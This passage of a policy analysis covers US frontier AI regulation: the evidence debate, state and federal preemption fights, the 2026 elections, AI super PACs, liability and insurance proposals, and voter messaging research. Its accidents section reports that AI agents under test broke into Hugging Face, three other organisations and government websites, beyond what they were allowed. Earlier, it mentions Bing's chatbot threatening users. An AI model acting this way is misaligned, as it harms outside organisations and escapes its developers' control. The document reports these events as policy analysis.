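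Casper and his co-authors argue more convincingly that such evidence is scarce partly because companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a victim could use the document in court. And a system can work well many times before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986.

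They therefore separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers work and what they must document. Weak evidence can justify waiting before banning a model's release, but it is a reason to adopt documentation rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 AI policy measures, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine fully and five partly. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI. No government had adopted the proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. SB 1047 would have come close by making that comparison relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

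Other researchers think nobody can yet estimate the risk of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that there are no past cases to check an estimate against. In a 17-author article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accept that policy can address uncertain risks, but they want strong evidence before governments commit to costly measures. Casper and his co-authors criticise the article for not disclosing that five of the authors had business ties. The complaint is fair, but it does not answer the article's case for requiring strong evidence first.

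The two sides disagree mainly about restrictions such as SB 1047's ban on release, which someone would have to apply before there was data from any catastrophe. They disagree less about reporting. Bommasani and colleagues also support registering models and reporting incidents, though they do not say what regulators should require. Most of SB 53 falls within this common ground.

Opponents of reporting rules reply that reports would lead to stricter laws later. They may be right, but that would happen only if the reports gave lawmakers convincing evidence that the danger was real, which is what people who ask for evidence say they want.

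### Who gives regulators evidence

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether officials receive far more research from companies than from anyone else. They used a language model to find every source cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, after checking the model's accuracy against comments that people had marked up by hand.

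Companies cited sources less often than most other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a company cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited laws and legal cases at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to the groups that represent them.

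Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Of the 779 organisations and other commenters examined, 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations. These 38 were of several kinds, with more civil society groups than companies.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments. They are less relevant to the problem Casper and his co-authors describe, because a company's most important evidence may be an unpublished test of its own model, which no citation count would detect. The study also could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, and it did not cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since the companies supply so little evidence themselves. That is possible, but a company may also cite few sources because it is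 describing its own experience.

### A patchwork of state laws

Companies that sell across the country would rather follow one law than 50. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600bn to the federal government by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561bn of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

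Some state laws do conflict. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that some states require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

But his example comes from laws on child safety online, and most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The laws for frontier developers are much more alike, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. A developer that reports every incident within 24 hours would meet the deadlines in both states. The patchwork is therefore a better reason to harmonise rules on everyday uses of AI than to block state laws on frontier models.

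### Federal preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the measure into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Popular Information reports that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard that year for a ban on state AI laws. The companies lost partly because state officials from both parties organised against the ban, which does not happen with most diffuse risks. The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the measure's main sponsor, voted to remove it once its failure was clear.

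President Trump then asked Congress to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A leaked draft of the order had drawn directly on a memo in which Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

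An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has consistently argued that neither the president nor a federal agency has the power to preempt these laws. Pressure from Washington can still influence state legislation without a court ruling. In Utah, a bill much like SB 53, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law in May 2026 while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

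The attempt to pass a federal law resumed in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Soon afterwards, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

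Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. The three barred areas cover most of what SB 53 does. Illinois's audit requirement might also be blocked if a court treated a duty enacted in 2026 as new.

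In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". The act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

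Bills that the old Congress does not pass lapse in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. The bill would then need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

A federal minimum standard also gives companies less reason to support the bill than chemical makers had in 2016. Under Trahan's revision, frontier developers would take on federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law.

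## AI accidents, public concern and the 2026 US elections

Until the summer of 2026, supporters of rules for frontier AI developers had to argue mostly from hypothetical accidents. In July the public learned that AI systems had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests by their developers. Americans elected a new Congress less than four months later, on 3 November. The year is therefore a rough test of whether accidents create support for preventive rules, as the elixir deaths of 1937 did for a safety rule on new medicines.

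### The accidents

The largest accident involved OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In late September OpenAI said that its agents had also probed US government websites.

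These were imperfect focusing events by Birkland's definition. They were sudden, suggested that worse could follow, and had an obvious culprit. But nobody is known to have been killed or hurt, and few people outside the affected organisations lost anything. The news also came out in stages over more than two months, mostly from the companies responsible, instead of reaching everyone at once. The closest earlier case may be the near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, which alarmed specialists but did not cost ordinary families any money.

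### What governments did afterwards

Five official responses came after the accidents, but several of them had started earlier.

| Response | What was already under way | What the accidents may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI developers, confirmed on 30 September | The inquiry itself | Its urgency |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, September | Nothing specific | Its existence |
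| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, September | Both bills, since 2025 | Their chances of becoming law |
| White House accord, 29 September | Companies' own safety plans | The president's willingness to sign |
| European Commission requests for information | The legal powers, under a 2024 law | The questions to ask |

Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hawley's inquiry is a clearer response to the accidents because he opened it to examine that attack.

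The California laws began as bills in early 2025. As first written, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems. AB 1405 covered the registration and conduct of AI auditors. The accidents came too late to have inspired either bill, but they may have made both harder to oppose in their last weeks. In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, a date the EU had set two years earlier.

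President Trump's position changed more than any other politician's. In mid-September he was still dismissing guardrails for AI. Two weeks later he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord, which promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Likely reasons include the accidents and pressure from some of the chief executives, who had called for a slower pace earlier that month. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it isn't a preventive rule.

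Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this record quite well. The accidents quickly led to inquiries and a promise, while the new statutes came from proposals legislators had already written.

### Opinion before the accidents

Large majorities of Americans already said they favoured safety rules. In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked them which of two goals the government should prioritise. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question combined AI safety with data security, which people may value because they worry about stolen passwords and bank details. It also mentioned no drawback to rules except slower development.

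A larger survey tested the same choice in a harder way. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report answers from 14,239 people in the United States, China, India, Brazil, Germany, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They published the study in July 2026 but ran the survey in December 2025, so it too measures opinion before the accidents.

Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was well above the midpoint in every country and among the highest in the United States. The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared pairs of proposals. Researchers randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, to find out how much each feature mattered.

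People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and the others about 44%, a 12-point advantage. These figures understate the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same priority. When the priorities differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time. The 12-point advantage was about four times as large as those for government control and international rules.

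A 60–40 split is much less lopsided than Gallup's 80 to 9. The two methods aren't directly comparable, but people seem to hold the preference less firmly when a proposal has other features. The experiment also covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not systems escaping their developers' control.

People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned further towards safety, whatever their political ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where support for regulation has changed after prominent events. If they are right, accidents should increase the demand for safety rules. Testing this would require asking the same questions again after July 2026.

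### The November exit polls

The most widely quoted figures on AI from the election come from a single survey. According to *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by Boston 25 News, the research firm SSRS surveyed more than 100,000 voters for AP and several television networks, including CBS, NBC, CNN and Fox. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it.

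NDTV Profit (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, instead puts the figure at two-thirds, citing NBC's exit poll. Since both organisations belong to the same project, the gap probably comes from rounding, later updates or using different parts of the sample. State figures are closer to the AP number. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, reports 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi.

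News organisations differed in how they described another question, which asked how much of a factor an issue had been in people's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were a major factor for over half of voters. AP wrote that about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor. The Cato Institute described the issue as "AI and data centers", which 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called a crucial or major factor.

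These descriptions almost certainly refer to the same question. A voter worried about an electricity bill and a voter worried about human extinction would both have answered yes. The result therefore cannot show that half the electorate voted on AI safety, or even on data centres.

Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls data centres a "top issue" for a majority based on this question. But about nine in ten voters also called the cost of living crucial or major. If 55% said the same of AI and data centres, at least 45% of all voters must have named both. Polls that made people choose one issue, or rank several, gave very different results.

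| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centres |
| Gallup, before the election | Importance of 11 issues | Tenth, ahead of climate change |
| SSRS exit poll, November | Crucial or major factor in the vote | Over half |
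| The same exit poll | Crucial factor | About a quarter |

Reason argues that even 3% is a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. In the worked example's district of 100,000 voters, 3% would be 3,000 people, enough to decide a close race if they were willing to switch parties. But many of them may already have supported the party they voted for. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

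### Electricity bills, jobs and children

Local ballot measures provide the strongest evidence that voters acted on anything related to AI. Reason counted 41 measures on data centres, most of them bans, temporary halts or zoning limits, and reported the day after the election that opponents had won all but two. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, gives 40 wins out of 41 and includes a Kansas measure on battery storage. NDTV Profit puts the number of cities at 43. Late results and different definitions could explain the differences. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results reflect national opinion less than the totals suggest.

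A data centre's noise and water use affect one area, and the people who live there know they are affected. They can often stop the project with a single vote on land use. Olson's theory would predict better organised resistance to a data centre than to a diffuse risk, such as a small chance of a catastrophe that could strike anyone.

People's reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local too. The researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale, which is close to an argument for a preventive rule.

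Reason says the main worry is electricity prices, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water use and jobs. The August survey suggests that electricity bills were less important than Reason reported, although people may mention fewer concerns when unprompted. None of these accounts lists loss of control over AI among the main concerns.

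A CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), asked separately about AI development and data centres. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. But 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, and only 29% supported one. Evidently, many people who oppose a nearby data centre do not want AI development to stop.

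The timing also suggests that the accidents did not cause the backlash. According to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45m between January and early September on advertisements mentioning data centres, so they were using the subject months before July. Opposition was about the same in the August survey (65%) and CNBC's October poll (63%). The polls used different wording and the first accidents were already public by August, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

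Winning candidates talked about various dangers. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, promised to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate chatbots. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, spoke of dangers to jobs, freedom and lives. AP suggested that job losses and a financial bubble were reasons for voters' pessimism about AI.

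Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology tycoons "build bunkers" while warning that AI could end humanity. He criticized the tycoons as much as the technology, and his win cannot show which part of the message people voted for.

### Whether the issue helped Democrats

Many Democrats who campaigned against data centres won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats elected governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions on data centres. CBS News exit-poll results (2026) show that in Ohio's Senate race, people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who beat the sitting Republican.

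In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting plans after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and personal characteristics. But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them, so dislike of Trump could explain both their opposition and their voting plans.

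*Reason* reports, however, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack. Alternatively, candidates may have tried the theme because they were already struggling in difficult races. Comparing advertisements with results cannot show which explanation is right.

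Dissatisfaction with Trump and the economy largely explains the Democratic victory. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and reports that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. Most voters also thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. Compared with these issues, AI probably had little separate effect on the national result.

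### The two super PAC networks

AI companies and investors funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Its large donors included the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and opposed letting federal law override state laws.

HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises an analysis by The Intercept, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1m to Public First. Anthropic gave millions, reportedly $20m, to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees other money for campaigning. HR NEWS also says each network's backers had commercial interests in the outcome.

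| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

The figures come from NDTV Profit, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Elon Musk spent more than $445m on the election, far more than either network.

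Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had about 39% and Bores had 35%. Leading the Future spent about $8m against Bores. Public First spent $15m supporting him, according to NDTV Profit, or about $13.2m, according to federal records cited by HR NEWS.

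The side with less AI money therefore won, but the race also drew other money. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent another $10m for him. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him known as an opponent of the AI industry. With so many influences on the race, the four-point gap cannot show whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. The vote also took place before the accidents became public.

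The result hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25m, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would give no more. The network still had $34m in cash late that month but had spent only $7.4m on general elections. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict something like this, because public attention can make an industry's support a burden to the candidate who receives it.

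### Why the totals differ

The amounts reported for each network vary widely, partly because some are for money promised and others are for money raised or spent. Leading the Future announced $140m in commitments, said it had raised $125m in the second half of 2025, and began 2026 with $70m in cash. Its main committee reported raising only $50.3m because affiliated groups collected the rest.

The spending figures also cover different activities. The Intercept counted $50.7m in spending by both networks on primaries. By 26 October they had spent another $8.5m on general elections, for a total of about $59m. The post-election figures, one of which Public First supplied itself, add up to at least $117m, nearly twice as much. These larger totals probably include nonprofit issue advertising, campaigns for state offices and spending in the final week, none of which would appear in a count of direct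 spending on federal races up to 26 October.

Reported spending differs even for a single race. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1m on Darline Graham, the Republican senator who lost to Andrews in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the figure at $4.8m and attribute it to a new super PAC closely linked to the network. The two figures probably describe much the same spending, so adding them would count it twice.

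### Why the win rates say little

A group can raise its success rate by choosing candidates who are going to win anyway, so Leading the Future's 85% is not necessarily a better result than Public First's 59%. If 40 of 48 candidates each have a 98% chance of winning without help and the other eight have an even chance, about 43 should win even if the group spends nothing.

Miller and colleagues report that Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. According to HR NEWS, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races. Public First spent much of its money on hard-fought primaries such as Bores's, where its candidates were less likely to win.

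South Carolina was a more demanding test because the money went to a candidate in danger of losing. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats gained across the country for reasons that had little to do with AI, and she might have lost by more without the advertisements. The national shift also makes Public First's record hard to interpret, because a Democrat who supported AI rules and won might have won just as easily without mentioning them.

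The winners also don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future, called for federal guardrails. In Florida the network spent more than $2m backing Byron Donalds for governor, but he favoured state AI rules that its donors opposed. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

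Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who promoted AI regulation in Colorado, both won House seats with Public First's help. They could act as the policy entrepreneurs that Wilson thought such rules needed. Their opponents have an easier task because they only have to block bills. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The group's donors can therefore get much of what they want even if most of the 48 candidates it backed do nothing for them.

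## Building support for preventive AI rules

Researchers and campaigners have proposed improving the odds of passing preventive AI rules by limiting the industry's political power, changing what it wants, or making voters care more. They have also proposed ways to help a rule survive after it passes.

### Acting before the industry is strong

Preventive rules win weak support partly because the firms that would pay for prevention are few and organised. A new industry takes time to organise, so a government might act first. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a growing industry. If policymakers already knew the best rule, they could impose it while the industry was small. But they can learn only a little about AI's effects on society in a laboratory. Most harms become apparent only as people use the technology, so policymakers learn faster when the industry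 grows faster. Growth also gives the industry political power, so it may be able to block the right rule by the time policymakers have identified it.

According to Callander, an industry's power depends on the votes it can deliver. Those votes depend on how many people the industry and its suppliers employ, how much money and public sympathy it has, and how many electoral districts it reaches. AI developers have plenty of money but little public sympathy. Data centres give them a presence in many districts but are often unwelcome there.

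Callander suggests giving an agency clear authority over AI early on. Congress usually needs a supermajority to change an agency's powers, so the industry would struggle to get that authority removed. He thinks a new agency that dealt only with AI would be less prone to capture by the industry. Naming one existing agency would at least stop companies from seeking out the friendliest regulator. He asks how finance would look today if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after.

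The U.S. Transportation Security Administration could act quickly on pipeline cybersecurity because it already had clear authority, which lends this proposal some support. But the supermajority requirement that would protect an AI agency also makes it hard to create one.

Callander's other remedy is to influence how the industry divides into companies. The government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and popular products, so that no company had every source of political strength. Some companies could still dominate their markets. In the best case, rivals would also oppose one another in politics and tell policymakers more about the technology as they lobbied.

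Dividing an industry could go wrong in two ways. Callander says his work with Li found that policymakers have more trouble getting firms to reveal what they know about harms when competition is stronger. Division can also spread the industry across more districts, which Cavers thought gave opponents of the 1930s drug bill their strength.

Some economists see the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Callander cites work by Joshua Gans on technologies whose harms people can discover only through use. In such cases, it can be best to let the industry grow despite the risk, or even to speed up its growth so that people learn about the harms sooner.

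Suppose the right rule would bring a net benefit of $100m and the wrong one a net loss of $50m. A government that acts now has an even chance of choosing correctly, so its expected gain is $25m. If it waits, it will know the right rule but may be too weak to pass it. Leaving aside any harm in the meantime, waiting is better if the government has more than a 25% chance of still passing the rule. If it could repeal a mistaken rule at once, the expected gain from acting now would rise to $50m, and waiting would be better only if the chance of passing the rule later were above 50%.

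The case for acting early depends on how quickly the industry gains power and how easily the government can correct mistakes. An industry's power doesn't always grow; the American truckers' lobby, for example, collapsed in the 1970s. Reporting duties largely avoid the choice between acting early and waiting, because they do little harm if they prove unnecessary and help policymakers learn in the meantime.

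### Making the industry pay for the worst case

If the firms bore more of the loss from an accident, they would still be organised but would have less reason to block a rule. Compulsory insurance would shift more of the loss onto the five firms in the worked example, which have $10bn each, but insurers might refuse to sell them enough cover for a $100bn accident.

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar rule for insurance companies. When one fails, other insurers must cover its customers' claims.

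In the worked example, each year there is about a 0.8% chance that one of a firm's four rivals causes an accident. Paying its share of the bill would then use up the firm's entire $10bn, which adds an expected loss of $80m a year.

| Yearly figures for one firm | Present law | Shared liability, no precautions | Shared liability, all five take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | $0 | $0 | $60m |
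| Expected loss from its own accidents | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| Expected loss from rivals' accidents | $0 | $80m | $0 |
| Total | $20m | $100m | $60m |

Under shared liability, each firm would gain $40m a year from a rule that made all five take precautions, and each would have reason to watch its rivals. Friedman expects developers to share safety research and agree to outside audits, and he would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

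A firm acting alone would still spend $60m to avoid only $20m of expected loss, so Friedman would charge riskier firms a larger share of the bill. But he suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its caution. A firm that spent $60m on precautions would owe as much as a careless firm of the same size.

Firms might also take less care if they expected rivals to share the cost of an accident. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the firm that caused the accident pay everything it can before the others pay anything. Cost sharing then wouldn't add to the temptation, but firms would still be tempted to take too little care because they can't lose more than they have.

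Together, the five firms could pay only $50bn of the $100bn, and paying it would bankrupt them all. A government might rescue the industry instead, but firms that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

Nuclear power provides a partial precedent. Under a scheme Congress adopted in 1975, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must all contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16bn. The law also caps the industry's liability, which made the scheme easier for operators to accept. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, the kind of monitoring Friedman hopes for. But they also feared stricter regulation and another accident that would discredit the whole industry, so shared liability may not have been the main reason for the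 inspections.

Firms would oppose the liability law too. Each pays an expected $20m under present law and would pay $60m under shared liability, even if every firm took precautions. The $40m difference equals what a direct safety rule would cost each firm. The liability law would therefore be no easier to pass than the rule, but once in force it would give firms a reason to support further safety rules instead of fighting each one.

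Compulsory insurance has the same political problem, and it reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh any carelessness that coverage encourages (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). An insured firm bears less of the loss, so it may take less care. But its insurer wants to avoid claims and can inspect the firm, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover it.

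Insurance is more likely to reduce the risk of disaster if the firm took too little care to begin with, perhaps because it could not pay for a disaster, was racing its rivals or had overconfident managers. It is also more likely to do so for catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers harmed by a product can stop buying it. Insurers have sometimes made matters worse by underpricing policies to win business, or by encouraging customers to treat safety as a formality and hide information.

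Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophes caused by a few major developers. A single specialised insurer would provide it, ideally one the developers owned jointly. No developer could use an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

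The insurer would also have to set a price without a record of past catastrophes. The fair premium in the worked example is $200m a year because the chance of an accident is 0.2% per firm. If the insurer knew only that the chance was between 0.02% and 2%, the fair premium could be anywhere between $20m and $2bn.

### What to tell voters

Campaigners use persuasion to address the second link, weak public support. They disagree about whether to warn of human extinction or to talk about harms people can already see, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from these harms.

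*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the fear of such distraction in three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

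The existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment they seemed to lower the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment found no drop. Participants generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Campaigners can therefore probably mention catastrophe without weakening concern about immediate harms, but a quarter of a point is a small gain. The experiments also measured beliefs about risk, which may not affect how people vote.

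In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person chose the most and least compelling message from each of 15 sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in between and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

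This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure how much any of them changes people's minds. The lowest-ranked message could still win support, but there was no control group to test this. The jobs result also calls for caution because people in focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had proposed randomised tests of AI messages in a Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 also found extinction the least motivating theme. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The British and American studies differ, however, on how well messages about jobs work.

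A real accident may make a catastrophe easier to believe in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used a dial to rate a script as they heard it. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

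Engagious reported no group sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole improvement. Most participants had never heard of the attack, although it had been public for about a month, so the story could affect them only after someone told it to them.

Participants in July supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found majority support for federal oversight when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, before the accidents became public. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, which only 8% preferred. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, but errors in the sample are unlikely to explain a 70-point gap.

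Approval is already so high that a better message could raise it only slightly. Raising the issue's salience is harder, and these studies provide only indirect evidence on that because none of them followed participants to an election.

Messages about nearer harms can draw attention to rules that don't prevent disasters. A campaign about chatbots and children may end with age limits, which do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend asking for measures that address both kinds of harm, such as testing before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Rules can come to serve purposes beyond their original one, as the TSA's powers over pipelines did, but only if lawmakers write them broadly enough.

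### Allies and their motives

Supporters can also look for allies inside the industry. DuPont supported the ozone treaty once it expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and an AI developer that already tests its models carefully may want a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a danger in such alliances. It applies Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. The campaigners, though they may be sincere, make it respectable for legislators to pass rules that burden the developers' smaller rivals. The result can be much the same as if the developers had lobbied for the rules themselves.

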